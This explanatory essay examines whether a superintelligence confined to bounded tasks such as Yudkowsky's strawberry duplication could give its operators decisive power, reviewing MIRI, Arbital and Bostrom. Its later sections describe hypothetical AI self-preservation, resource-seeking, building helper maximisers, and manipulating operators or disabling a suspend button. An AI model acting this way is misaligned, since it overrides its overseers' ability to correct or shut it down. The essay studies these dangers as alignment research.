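# Could a superintelligence limited to one bounded task give someone decisive power?

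## The claim, its origin and its terms

Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers argue that a superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever directs it, even if it only ever carried out small, bounded tasks. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person at almost every kind of thinking. Their usual example is the *simple strawberry task*, in which someone asks the machine to put one strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, and the machine does so and stops. A child could do this, and its connection to ruling the world is not obvious.

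The claim concerns an AI that could do a great many difficult things but does only the one its owners ask for. The claimed power comes from the owners' ability to ask for something else, not from the strawberry itself. The phrase "an AI that only does small tasks" could also describe a machine that can move fruit and do nothing else, but the claim is not about that kind of machine.

### Tasks, oracles and sovereigns

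Much of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who set it down around 2016 on Arbital, an online reference work. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a *task* as a goal that a system can meet as fully as possible by working on a limited region of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because it covers paperclips anywhere and at any future time, and more effort always yields a better result. The model problem in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) is to have an AI paint all cars pink without turning everything it can ever reach into pink cars.

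The limit on effort is the hardest part of the definition to meet. There must be no series of ever more laborious plans that the system would rank as better and better. Some goals look bounded but fail this test. For example, an enchanted broomstick told to fill a cauldron keeps pouring because each extra bucket makes success slightly more certain.

A *task AI* is a highly capable AI that carries out a series of bounded orders from people and pursues no long-term aims of its own. Its *operators* are the people or organisation choosing the tasks and giving the orders. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI able to learn and work across all the fields that people can) lists reasons why such a system might be safer than one that directs itself. It can question its operators before and during the job, and it needs no more power than the job requires. A description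 of "cure cancer" that rules out killing the patients would be hard to write, but it is probably simpler than a description of everything people value. The hoped-for reduction in difficulty is only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

A task AI is limited in what it tries to bring about, but it can still act without supervision. It might work in a laboratory for a month without consulting anybody. A reader commenting on Arbital's definition complained that "task AI" suggests a system without autonomy, when the idea allows for an autonomous agent that accepts a good enough result.

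The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed a similar classification in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie*, an older name for a task AI, carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A *sovereign* acts on its own in pursuit of goals that may reach far into the future. Grace points out that an AI doing an ordinary office job without supervision would also count as a sovereign, although the word suggests a monarch. Yudkowsky, unlike Bostrom, counts an oracle as a kind of task AI.

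Bostrom thought there was little difference between genies and sovereigns, and that each type could more or less do the work of the others. He also thought that anyone able to make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI. If that is right, these labels describe how people intend to control a machine and indicate very little about how much it could do. Bostrom also warned that an oracle's operators could misuse it even if it worked exactly as its designers intended.

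### A position and an outcome

Bostrom's book also calls what the operators stand to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might fall well short today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because a ruler may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. A state could have enough warheads to wreck civilisation without governing it. The definition does not require anyone to use the advantage, so a government could hold one for years without conquering anyone.

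People often confuse this with Yudkowsky's *pivotal act*, an action that greatly improves humanity's long-run prospects, usually by stopping others from building a dangerous AI. The standard in Arbital's *Pivotal act* is a large positive difference a billion years later. It is deliberately high so that people cannot promote a favourite project by claiming a tenuous link to the fate of the world. Curing cancer does not meet it, nor does making a billion dollars on the stock market. Researchers once applied "pivotal" to catastrophes too, but by late 2021 they used it only for good events.

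A card analogy shows how large a change must be to count as pivotal. Suppose the world is dealing from a deck with a few aces until an ace turns up. The aces stand for superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad. An event that raises the share of aces that are red from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal, while a rise from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable but too small to count.

A decisive strategic advantage is a position of power, while a pivotal act is an event that changes the world's prospects, and either can occur without the other. In an example from Arbital, a task AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed, which gives them more than eight centuries of work for each month that passes outside the computer. The copies govern nobody, and they may still fail to solve the problem of making advanced AI do what people intend.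 The event is pivotal because they can now take their time while everyone else is in a hurry. Conversely, a dictator could hold a decisive strategic advantage and do nothing good with it. Arbital lists even a unified world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology as only a borderline case of a pivotal act.

In practice the two may be closer than their definitions suggest. Another candidate on the same list is a task AI that prevents any hostile superintelligence from arising, even if only temporarily. Anyone who could stop every laboratory and government, including those that object, from creating one would seem to have most of what Bostrom's term describes, whether or not they wanted to rule.

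### From one strawberry to two

The strawberry example entered this literature as a problem about meaning. In *Goal-concept identification*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked how to convey to an AI that someone who requests a strawberry wants a real one, not a plastic imitation. He deliberately left out side effects and the possibility that the AI would mug someone to get the strawberry.

By September of that year, the example in Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016) had the strawberry on a pedestal in front of a webcam. One person shows the machine various objects, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. A sufficiently clever learner will find that the rule that best fits its training is "whatever gets the button pressed". A convincing plastic model satisfies that rule, and so does a small robot that runs across the room and presses the button itself. Yudkowsky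 remarked that a human could do the job properly by going to the supermarket. Neither page discusses power over other people.

The simple strawberry task in its present form comes from a talk that Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave at Google in 2017. The published version, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, describes the task in a footnote: "put a strawberry on a plate without producing any catastrophic side-effects". Soares wanted to show how little anyone understood about building smarter-than-human AI. A programmer with an unlimited computer can write a perfect chess player by searching every possible line of moves, but Soares could not use the same computer to produce a smarter-than-human AI that did even this one task. Nor could he produce one that pursued an open-ended goal, such as filling the universe with as much diamond as possible.

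In the same talk, Soares set aside for later the worry that the wrong people might get such an AI first. He argued that well-intentioned people could not yet "leverage a general AI system to do good things even if they tried". The strawberry example therefore originated in an argument that would-be operators were helpless. The claim about decisive power assumes that someone has overcome this helplessness, and concerns what that person could then do. Soares's talk does not support that assumption, and quoting the strawberry example as though it did would misrepresent the argument it came from.

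The harder version was in circulation by February 2018, when MIRI published a transcript of Yudkowsky's conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris (*Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*). In this *strawberry duplication task*, the AI must make two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level. Yudkowsky said he chose it because it is hard enough to force the AI to invent its own biotechnology, but clearly possible under the laws of physics. It also raises no deep moral question. He thought that anyone who could get the two strawberries onto a plate without destroying the universe had done 90 per cent of the work of aligning an AI, "if not 99%".

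The two tasks support the claim about power to different degrees. Putting one strawberry on a plate takes almost no ability, so a machine that does it shows only that it behaves as intended. Arguing from this task to decisive power requires the separate assumption that the machine is a superintelligence. Making two strawberries that match cell for cell would require control of living tissue well beyond that of any human laboratory. That control would plausibly also help in making medicines and pathogens, but how far it would extend to other ends is less certain, since some of what the machine learned might apply only to strawberries.

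In a 2022 essay, Soares described Yudkowsky's problem as a task in which an AI must copy a strawberry at the level of cells, put the two strawberries on a plate, and then do nothing else. Each part of the task tests something. Copying at the level of cells tests the AI's capability. Copying a strawberry rather than doing something else shows that its makers can direct it. Doing nothing else afterwards indicates that it is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and shut it down, or that it understands very well what people ordinarily mean by inaction.

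A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. An incapable system produces no strawberries and does no harm. A capable one that nobody can direct may produce something other than strawberries, with unpredictable consequences. A system that is both capable and directed at the right goal may still be dangerous. In the conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky described how it might build further superintelligences to help, prevent its own shutdown, or put giant fortresses around the strawberries to bring the probability of success as close to 1 as it could. The 2017 wording covered this danger with the phrase about catastrophic side effects. "Do nothing else" is stricter, but any machine that grows fruit uses electricity and chemicals and warms the room, so the phrase can't be taken literally and someone still has to specify which effects count.

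### Whose leverage

Saying that a superintelligence could be "leveraged" into world power leaves open who would gain that power. The operators may use an obedient machine to get ahead of everybody else, or the AI itself may turn the abilities, equipment and trust that come with its job into power of its own. The claim at issue is about the operators. An AI that seized control of the world while doing even the simple strawberry task would have failed it, because the task forbids catastrophic side effects and a takeover is one.

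Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted expert opinion about superintelligence into three doctrines that separate these outcomes. According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. This assumes that the operators keep control of what they have built. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but they expect people to lose control and the advantage to go to the AI. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect machines to take over much human work without enabling any one actor to prevail over all the others. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between these positions.

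Doubt that a superintelligence would stay within its task is a good reason to reject the claim that its operators could gain decisive power. But that doubt is not reassuring, because if the AI is as capable as both camps suppose and its limits fail, the AI itself may gain that power.

### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument needs five premises, and each has its opponents.

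1. The system is capable enough for hard physical engineering. *Adherents of the replacement doctrine, who expect slower progress, dispute this for the near future.*
2. It stays within whatever task it is given. *Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that present methods can secure this in a system so capable.*
3. The operators choose the task. *Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who commented on Grace's summary, saw a case for a machine able to refuse a genocidal command.*
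4. Some bounded task confers decisive power. *Adherents of the replacement doctrine deny it, and other critics deny it of any system restricted enough to be safe.*
5. Rivals cannot match or stop the system in time. *People who expect several well-matched developers reject this.*

If all five premises hold, the operators can gain a decisive strategic advantage. Whether they would take it and whether they should have the chance are separate questions. Many people who object to premise 3 accept that operators would choose the task, but think nobody should be in that position.

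Premise 4 needs only one example, and because a task AI carries out orders in series, several modest tasks might work as well as one large one. Premise 2 covers *whatever* task the operators set, so it must hold for the task that confers the power. That task may be far larger and messier than anything involving strawberries, so even perfect performance on strawberry tasks would not establish the premise.

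The premises must also all be true of the same machine. Arbital describes an oracle that can output only machine-checkable proofs of mathematical theorems chosen in advance. It would be very hard for such a system to stray outside its task, but there is also no obvious way to use it to change the world's prospects. At the other extreme, a machine that could shut down every rival AI project would plainly satisfy premise 4, but the abilities it needed would make premise 2 much harder to believe. Premise 5 also makes premise 2 harder to believe, because a developer who fears losing the race has a strong reason to loosen the limits that premise 2 relies on. A critic arguing with Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital's page about task AIs thought that a system that has to wait for human instructions would be "obviously operating at an incredible disadvantage" against one that could predict them.

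## The case that a safe task AI would give its operators decisive power

No laboratory can copy a strawberry cell by cell, so a machine given that task would have no earlier successes to imitate. It would have to map the cells in one particular fruit, probably by measuring them more finely than any present instrument can. Then it would have to invent a way to grow or place living cells in the same arrangement, keep them alive while it worked, and check the result. Few of these steps are specific to strawberries, so a system that can complete them unaided can do new engineering in general, and its makers would have to make a deliberate effort to limit that ability to the one task.

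Suppose the operators can also direct the machine to work on the strawberry and trust it to stop when it has finished. They then know how to get hard, original engineering out of a superhuman machine and survive. Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger have argued that this ability gives the operators most of what anyone would need to change the world's prospects, because people who can safely aim such a system at a strawberry can aim it at something that matters.

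Bensinger put the argument most clearly in 2022, in an online exchange with a sceptic. He defined "strawberry alignment" as the ability to use an AGI safely and reliably for the strawberry duplication task. This seemed to him vastly easier than using one safely for something like *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then bring that about. He also thought strawberry alignment was similar, in both difficulty and kind, to what people will need an AGI to do to keep humanity from killing itself with other AGIs.

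It matters more for the argument that the tasks are similar in kind than that they are similarly difficult. Copying a strawberry and, say, building a brain scanner are both demanding physical tasks with a definite end, and neither requires the machine to work out what people ultimately value. Skill at controlling a machine during one task should therefore carry over, at least in part, to the other.

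Bensinger called strawberry alignment the main obstacle, but not the whole problem. Somebody would still have to build the system, choose an act that ends the danger and carry it out. With strawberry alignment solved, he gave humanity "double-digit odds" of surviving and flourishing, which could mean as little as 10 per cent. He also expected this level of alignment to be brittle, since it depends on people picking exactly the right tasks and procedures.

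### Routes from a task to power

Yudkowsky wants a powerful act because he expects dangerous AGI to spread quickly. Once AGI exists and developers can scale it to dangerous levels, he expects it to stay with a very few actors for three months to two years at best. After that, too many people will have code that would destroy the world if someone turned up its intelligence. He thinks one of the early actors must prevent this before the period ends. He knows of no act that would do so without superintelligence, and if there were one, people could carry it out today.

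This explains why operators would need great power, but the argument relies on examples to show that a task AI could supply it. Arbital lists three main candidates: running human researchers as fast computer emulations, enhancing human intelligence, and preventing hostile superintelligences from arising. A fourth, nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules), counts only if it leads directly to one of the others.

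Human enhancement meets the bar only if the best enhanced people are markedly cleverer than the cleverest people alive now. An extremely expensive treatment that added five IQ points, and was unreliable in people who are already very bright, would fall well short. A widely used gene therapy that raised everyone to an IQ of at least 120 would be a borderline case. Most of humanity would gain enormously, but the therapy would add nobody at the top, and the hope is that unusually able people will solve problems that have defeated everyone so far.

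Enhancement could also take too long. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy statement guessed that repeated embryo selection could produce much cleverer people within a century or two. A task AI might find a far quicker method, but if it worked only before birth, the operators would still wait about twenty years for the children to grow up. To fit within Yudkowsky's interval, the treatment would have to work on adults.

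The third route, stopping rivals, looks most like domination. Yudkowsky's example is a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines, released into the open air, that melts every graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip on which developers train AI. He uses it to illustrate how much power would be required and says that he does not plan to do it. He thinks it would be hard to do safely, because the nanomachines would have to work all over the world, amid endless complications. He has in mind another act that he thinks would be safer but just as politically unacceptable today, and he has not said what it is. He has also used a milder example, melting every computing cluster with more than four GPUs, again as an illustration and not a plan.

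Yudkowsky's stand-in example can convey scale, but it can't show that a safer act of equal power exists, and nobody else can check an act he keeps to himself. Still, if a machine could find and destroy one kind of chip in every country against the owners' will, as in the example, it could presumably destroy much other equipment, including weapons. Its operators would then have something very close to a decisive strategic advantage.

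Bensinger's sceptic drew that conclusion and described the plan as an AI that takes over the world without killing anyone. Bensinger objected to the comparison with conquerors. He replied that in past attempts to take over the world, everyone would not have died if nobody had acted, and it mattered who did the acting. He accepted that the moral hazards would be serious whoever ran the system, and he did not deny that the operators would have the power.

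### Fifty researchers at ten thousand times normal speed

The emulation route is the one worked out in most detail in public writing. In Arbital's example of the fifty researchers, the operators have forbidden their machine to model human minds in great detail, but it can build molecular devices. They tell it to make something that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible, and it finds a way to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases.

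At 10,000 times normal speed, each copy lives through 10,000 months in one calendar month:

10,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 833 years for each researcher

50 × 833 ≈ 41,700 researcher-years in all

The outside world would need half a million researchers to put in as many hours during the same month. Even they would not match the fifty copies, because much research consists of steps that depend on earlier steps. The half a million people would have only a month to take those steps one after another, while each copy would have the equivalent of more than eight centuries.

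The same ratio is a disadvantage whenever the copies have to wait for something in the outside world. A one-day laboratory experiment would take 27 years of their time, and a three-week training run on an ordinary computing cluster would take about 575. Their speed would therefore help most in mathematics and theory, and least in fields that advance by experiment. How much they could achieve on alignment depends on how much of it can be solved by thinking alone, which nobody knows.

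Arbital still counts the event as pivotal because of what would have happened without it. An advance in mathematics is one contribution among many, so it would probably have little effect on humanity's prospects. The fifty emulations would be the only ones in a world that would otherwise have none. They would give one group time that nobody else in the race has, and would change the best strategy for nearly everyone concerned with AI.

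At the end of the month the operators do not dominate anyone. They govern no more territory than before, they have no new weapons, and other governments can ignore them. But they could have had the copies spend 40,000 researcher-years on code-breaking or weapons design, which would be a frightening asset, and the AI would not have had to do anything further. The emulation task may therefore put a decisive strategic advantage within its operators' reach, provided that the copies cooperate. The copies are people who think 10,000 times faster than their employers, and they might refuse their orders. In that case the power would have gone to them, not to the operators or the AI.

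### Many small orders

Building a brain scanner is a large task, and cautious operators could split it into smaller ones. They might first ask the AI to design an instrument that maps a small piece of nerve tissue, then to build one, then to scan a mouse, and then to write software that runs the scan. Each of these jobs is a task in the full sense, and the AI has no goals between them. But the operators do have goals, and they remember what they have already obtained, so they can supply the long-term plan that the designers kept out of the AI.

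Limiting the effect of each task does not limit the combined effect of many tasks. If a safety rule caps the effect of any one task at *d*, the total effect of *n* tasks can be as large as *n* × *d*. However small *d* is, that total has no ceiling unless something also caps *n*. The total probably grows faster than this, because the product of one task often helps with the next. If each task increased what the operators could do by 10 per cent, fifty tasks would multiply it by about 117 and a hundred by nearly 14,000. These rates are only illustrative, and real returns might well diminish, but the rule alone would not stop the total from growing.

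An outside body could limit the series of orders by approving each one, or the designers might give the machine a lifetime budget of effects and have it shut down permanently when the budget runs out. These rules restrict the operators, who may be able to remove them if they own the machine and understand how it works. The instruction to "do nothing else" in the strawberry duplication task doesn't limit the series, because it applies only until somebody gives the machine another order.

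A hundred unremarkable tasks might together give the operators decisive power, so critics don't refute the argument by failing to find a single bounded task that would. But a long series of tasks takes time, which gives rivals more opportunity to notice and react.

### The least dangerous task that would be enough

Some routes require less of the machine than others, so people who accept the argument have a reason to look for the one that requires the least. According to Arbital, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if it could do that act but not certain other things. The act must be strong enough to change the world's prospects while requiring as little as possible of a machine that nobody fully trusts, and these requirements conflict. Melting the world's GPUs would be strong enough but would require a lot of the machine, while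 an oracle restricted to proofs would require little but has no evident pivotal use. Emulation may be a reasonable compromise, since most of the dangerous work could take place in one building.

MIRI (2017) set out a strategy along these lines in its fundraising appeal. It worked backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each stage what would most likely have come just before. Before humanity can settle on a good future, it needs a stable period in which to think. That requires an end to the "acute risk period", when somebody's AGI might cause a catastrophe. Ending the acute risk period requires some new technology, and MIRI thought task-directed AGI was the most likely way to develop it soon enough. If early AGI was safe to use at all, a project could automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks" that would together be sufficient.

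The system for this job was a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned AGI with the fewest capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. Bensinger's *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explained that "minimal" referred to the system's capabilities and not, as some readers had thought, to the amount of work on safety. He wanted developers to over-engineer the system for safety and also keep its capabilities to a minimum, because every capability they have to align adds difficulty and more points of failure. He did not want them to rely on the system being weak, so a good design would still fail safely if the system turned out much cleverer than they intended. Ideally, it would never search for solutions to problems they did not want solved. Bensinger also explained that the strategy was a forecast of how success would probably come about, if it came at all, and that MIRI was not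 trying to build an AGI itself.

Even a "minimal" system would have to be able to stop every other developer from causing a catastrophe. That is a very high minimum, so the word should not reassure anyone worried about the operators' power. If MIRI was right that such a system was possible, then some set of bounded tasks would give its operators extraordinary leverage. MIRI did not prove this, and it did not name the "number of plausible future technologies" that it wrote could end the risk period. A reader who later asked Bensinger which ones it meant could only guess at emulation and intelligence enhancement.

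MIRI recognised how much would depend on the people in charge. The appeal called for an "operationally adequate" project, with strong secrecy, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good and enough of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. Bensinger later explained that trustworthy command meant, among other things, that managers without technical training could not interfere if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abandon the project. In 2017 MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

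### From one good project to a halt

MIRI no longer recommends looking for such a project. In its 2024 strategy statement, it recalled that Soares had concluded in December 2020 that the research it began in 2017 had "largely failed", and announced that it would now work mainly for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had previously put more hope in a technical solution because such an agreement would obviously be hard to get and enforce. It changed its mind because it lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than it had expected. It still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew of.

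The contrast with 2017 is clearest in a post from September 2025, in which MIRI (2025) imagined a single project under tight international controls, with all other frontier development banned. These conditions are in some ways more favourable than the lead MIRI had once hoped an adequate project might have, yet it concluded, "By far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die." Two months later, its governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues (2026) judged the proposal technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but admitted that the political will did not yet exist. MIRI has kept to this position.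 According to *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (MIRI, 2026), it urged the US government in an article in *The Hill* to lead the coordination of a global halt.

This change concerns a different premise from the claim about the operators' power. MIRI has lost hope that anyone will build, in time, a superintelligence that stays within its task, but it has not argued that people who had one would gain little from it. If anything, the appeal for a worldwide ban makes more sense assuming that a superintelligence would be enormously powerful in anyone's hands.

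Some of its staff do treat the step from a capable AI to a decisive advantage as unresolved. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examined a project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and establish control over its development worldwide. They listed converting a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a separate difficulty from keeping the lead and keeping control of the AI, and they included how to do it among the questions that still need research. Yet they rated the risk that such a project would lock in a bad world order as high, alongside high risks of war and of losing control of the AI. The high rating for lock-in suggests they thought the project could gain decisive power.

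Soares and Yudkowsky have kept one of the old routes but reversed its order. On the 2017 view, a task AI might come first and supply the technology to enhance human minds. By 2024, MIRI reported, both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability, and that people should first enhance themselves, for instance through emulation, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Without a superintelligence to invent it, this enhancement would probably take much longer, which gives them another reason to want a long halt.

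### Is the strawberry a fair test?

An alignment researcher raised a different objection to Bensinger's comparison between strawberries and the larger task, suspecting that getting an AI to copy a strawberry and then do nothing else might be significantly harder than achieving the alignment people actually need. Suppose developers make an AI that cares about human life. After copying the strawberry, it would have to do nothing while about 1.8 people die every second and other developers may be close to building something lethal. It might well refuse because it cares about human life, and so fail the test even though its developers had achieved something better than passing it.

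The researcher also thought both halves of the task were unnatural goals for a mind. Even with a deep understanding of human motivation, it would be very hard to raise a child to value copying one strawberry and little else. If AI systems get their values from reinforcement learning (training by reward), as he believed humans do, it may be no easier to give them such a narrow goal. He thought no one should expect a mind trained to great sophistication to stop after one success, even in the easier case of breeding a single puppy. The AI would probably repeat the kind of thinking that produced the first puppy to find a way to produce a second, and it would notice that it had to survive to do so.

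Bensinger's definition partly answers this. He defined strawberry alignment as the ability to use a system safely for the job, which does not require the machine to value strawberries. A laboratory technician can copy a sample and go home without valuing copied samples above everything else. The point about stopping is harder to dismiss, because a technician who goes home has plenty of other things to do, while the machine must be content to do nothing. A defender of the test can reply that it is meant to check whether the machine will stop. An AI that acts uninvited whenever it believes lives are at stake is safe only if its beliefs and values are right. If they are slightly wrong, its operators will want it to stand idle when they ask.

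A related objection is that an AI that works out and serves human wishes might be easier to build than one that safely moves fruit. Another researcher argued that what a given agent wants probably has a fairly short mathematical description, whereas "without undesirable side effects" may be harder to define because the word "undesirable" hides a great deal of complexity. Yudkowsky replied that people have no settled list of preferences for a machine to read, and that a dangerously intelligent system could fool the human judges who were supposed to train it. He thought it would be much harder to instil humanity's extrapolated wishes in such a system than to make it accept correction.

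Bensinger conceded that task AI might turn out to be harder than CEV in principle. But he said nobody would get full CEV running within a year or two of the first AGI, whereas he thought a limited system was at least conceivable in that time. He also thought a hurried attempt at CEV that was 95 per cent right was far more likely to cause suffering on an enormous scale than a limited system with a small task that was 95 per cent right.

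These objections seriously weaken the strawberry test as a measure of whether humanity will survive, since developers might fail it and still build something benign. They weaken the claim about operators much less, because that claim applies only if the operators have a machine that does what it is told and then stops. If the first superintelligence is instead a well-meaning one that will not stand idle, its makers have what Bostrom calls a sovereign rather than a task AI, and they cannot direct its power even if it uses that power kindly.

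## The case that the task would not stay bounded

The operators gain power from their machine only if it stops when the job is done. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that anyone yet knows how to build such a machine, and they expect the AI itself to end up with the power.

In the 2017 talk that MIRI published, Soares worried that a system could follow its instructions exactly, and that following them hard enough would look much like ambition. His example was the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. The argument doesn't require the machine to be malicious, and Soares called it confused to imagine an AI breaking free of its source code or developing a human desire for power.

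### A cauldron that is never certainly full

Mickey Mouse gives the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom predicts the score that each available action would bring and takes the action with the highest prediction. Arbital adds a deadline of 1 p.m. and counts the cauldron as full once it is 90 per cent full. The job now looks bounded in every respect, because it concerns one cauldron and one morning, a few buckets are enough for the top score, and a second cauldron earns no extra points.

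An *expected-utility maximiser* always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score. Since the only possible scores are 1 and 0, the broom's expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. The problem is that this probability never quite reaches 1, because the camera may be faulty, the broom's memory may include a bucket it never poured, or the cauldron may have a slow leak.

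Suppose 1 per cent of doubt remains when the cauldron first looks full, and each further check (with a top-up if necessary) halves the doubt. After *n* checks the expected score is

1 − 0.01 × (½)ⁿ

| Extra checks | Remaining doubt | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.9975 |
| 5 | 0.031% | 0.99969 |
| 10 | 0.00098% | 0.99999 |

The tenth check adds only about 0.00001 to the score. But the effort doesn't lower the broom's score, and a maximiser chooses the higher score however small the difference. An eleventh check would halve the doubt again, and so would each one after it, so there is no last check. Arbital's definition of a task rules out this kind of endless series, which leads the broom to work as hard as it can and flood the workshop.

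The deadline does not prevent this, because a hundred brooms can make more checks before 1 p.m. than one can. A maximiser short of time therefore has a reason to build more.

Mickey might penalise the broom for effort. If each check subtracted 0.0001 points, the broom would stop after six, because the sixth check adds about 0.00016 points and the seventh would add only 0.00008. But this limits only the kinds of effort that somebody remembered to penalise. Soares listed some of what Mickey's own score would contain: minus 10 for a flooded workshop, minus a million for a death, plus 0.2 if the result is funny, "and a whole lot more". He also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that an optimiser will often push whatever its goal omits to an extreme value. A broom that loses points for checks but not for using water may use a great deal of water. An impact penalty, which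 subtracts points for changes to the world in general, is a more ambitious version of the same fix.

### From buckets to power

Extra buckets remove only some kinds of doubt. Suppose half of the broom's 1 per cent doubt comes from faulty equipment and the other half from the chance that someone will switch it off or empty the cauldron before 1 p.m. To reduce the second half, the broom has to keep people from interfering, perhaps by hiding, locking the workshop, or persuading Mickey to go home. Money, materials and computing power would help with both halves.

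Resources, continued operation and freedom from interference make a machine more likely to succeed at even a tiny task. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, because machines with very different goals would have reasons to seek the same means. In an example that Soares took from Russell, a robot on its way to fetch milk chooses the safer of two routes because it can't bring back the milk if it is destroyed, not because it fears death.

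Seizing power is risky, however, and for a small task the risk may outweigh the benefit. Suppose a broom that works quietly has a 99.9 per cent chance of filling the cauldron. If an attempt to take control of the neighbourhood would fail one time in a hundred and leave the cauldron empty, its chance of success is at most 99 per cent, so a maximiser should not try it. A maximiser should try to take control only if it is so capable that the attempt adds less risk than it removes. On this argument, a moderately capable maximiser would show restraint and a superintelligent one would act drastically, so good behaviour by the first is weak evidence of how the second would behave.

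The harder the task, the more a superintelligence could gain by taking risks to get more resources. If it had only a 60 per cent chance of copying a strawberry cell by cell with the resources it was given, even a fairly risky attempt to get more laboratories and time could improve its odds. The same reasoning applies to the tasks that would give operators decisive power, because they are also hard.

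### Settling for good enough

The simplest repair is to stop maximising. A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected score passes a fixed threshold, which Arbital sets at 0.95 for the broom. A plan with a 99 per cent chance of filling the cauldron passes, so the broom gains nothing by looking for better but ever more laborious plans. This finally appears to meet Arbital's definition of a task.

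The rule permits a moderate plan but doesn't require one. If flooding the workshop has a 99.99 per cent chance of filling the cauldron, that plan passes too, and the broom may carry out whichever of the two it considers first. A plan to build a second machine that maximises might also pass. The rule also doesn't cover anything after the deadline, so a broom that fills the cauldron by noon and destroys the world at two o'clock scores as well as one that fills it and then stops.

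An AI given a bounded task could still have internal parts with unbounded goals. For example, a routine that manages its memory might try to save as much space as possible, a goal with no natural end. Soares warned that a safe overall goal may not protect designers if they can't tell whether any such part is itself a resourceful maximiser.

A threshold can even push a machine towards drastic plans. If no modest plan for duplicating the strawberry has more than a 60 per cent chance of success, a satisficer with a 95 per cent threshold must either give up or find a more drastic plan. The operators could lower the threshold and accept more failures, but they would have to know in advance how hard the task was.

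Soares's talk listed three open problems in this area: getting a system not to try too hard, keeping it away from absurd strategies, and preventing large unexpected effects. The quantiliser, which picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of actions, is an attempt to solve the first.

### The suspend button

Mickey could also keep a button that suspends the broom. A broom scored only on the cauldron expects to do worse if he presses it, so it has a reason to stop him. Soares therefore tried giving the broom points for being suspended:

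Button off: 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

Button on: 1 if the broom is suspended, 0 if it is not

The word "suspended" may have loopholes. For example, the broom could lie still while a helper it had built kept pouring. Even with a perfect definition, the broom's chance of success depends on whether Mickey presses the button. If it has a 0.99 chance of filling the cauldron and a 0.9999 chance of suspending itself properly, it is more likely to succeed when he presses the button, so it has a reason to frighten him into pressing it. If suspension were harder than filling the cauldron, it would have a reason to keep him away from the button.

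The natural remedy is to make the two cases worth the same, by adding a correction *θ* to the score whenever the button is on:

*θ* = best expected cauldron score − best expected suspension score

With the numbers above, *θ* is 0.99 − 0.9999 = −0.0099. The broom expects 0.99 whether or not Mickey presses, so it gains nothing by influencing him.

The broom also gains nothing by keeping the button working. Suppose a wire comes loose and Mickey's press has no effect. The broom carries on filling the cauldron and expects 0.99, the same as if the wire were sound, so it has no reason to repair it. It behaves as though nobody would ever press the button. It won't attack the button, but it will accept a software update that deletes the button's code, and it may build helpers that ignore the button. Soares wanted operators to be able to switch the machine between its two goals, and he wanted the machine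 not to care which goal was active but to want to keep the switch intact. In 2017 he knew of no method that achieved all three.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes a different approach and proposes building a system whose goal is to be shut down. It responds to the objection that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down, arguing that the problem is not so serious.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Their experiments, which the philosopher David Thorstad describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), used small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button that prolongs the run. The trained agents chose almost at random between short and long runs, and in each they collected nearly as many coins as its length allowed. Thorstad objects that such an agent still picks at random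 when the longer run offers vastly more coins. That might be a serious fault in an assistant with open-ended duties, but it may matter less in a task AI, whose operators can order another run.

### How far the theory reaches

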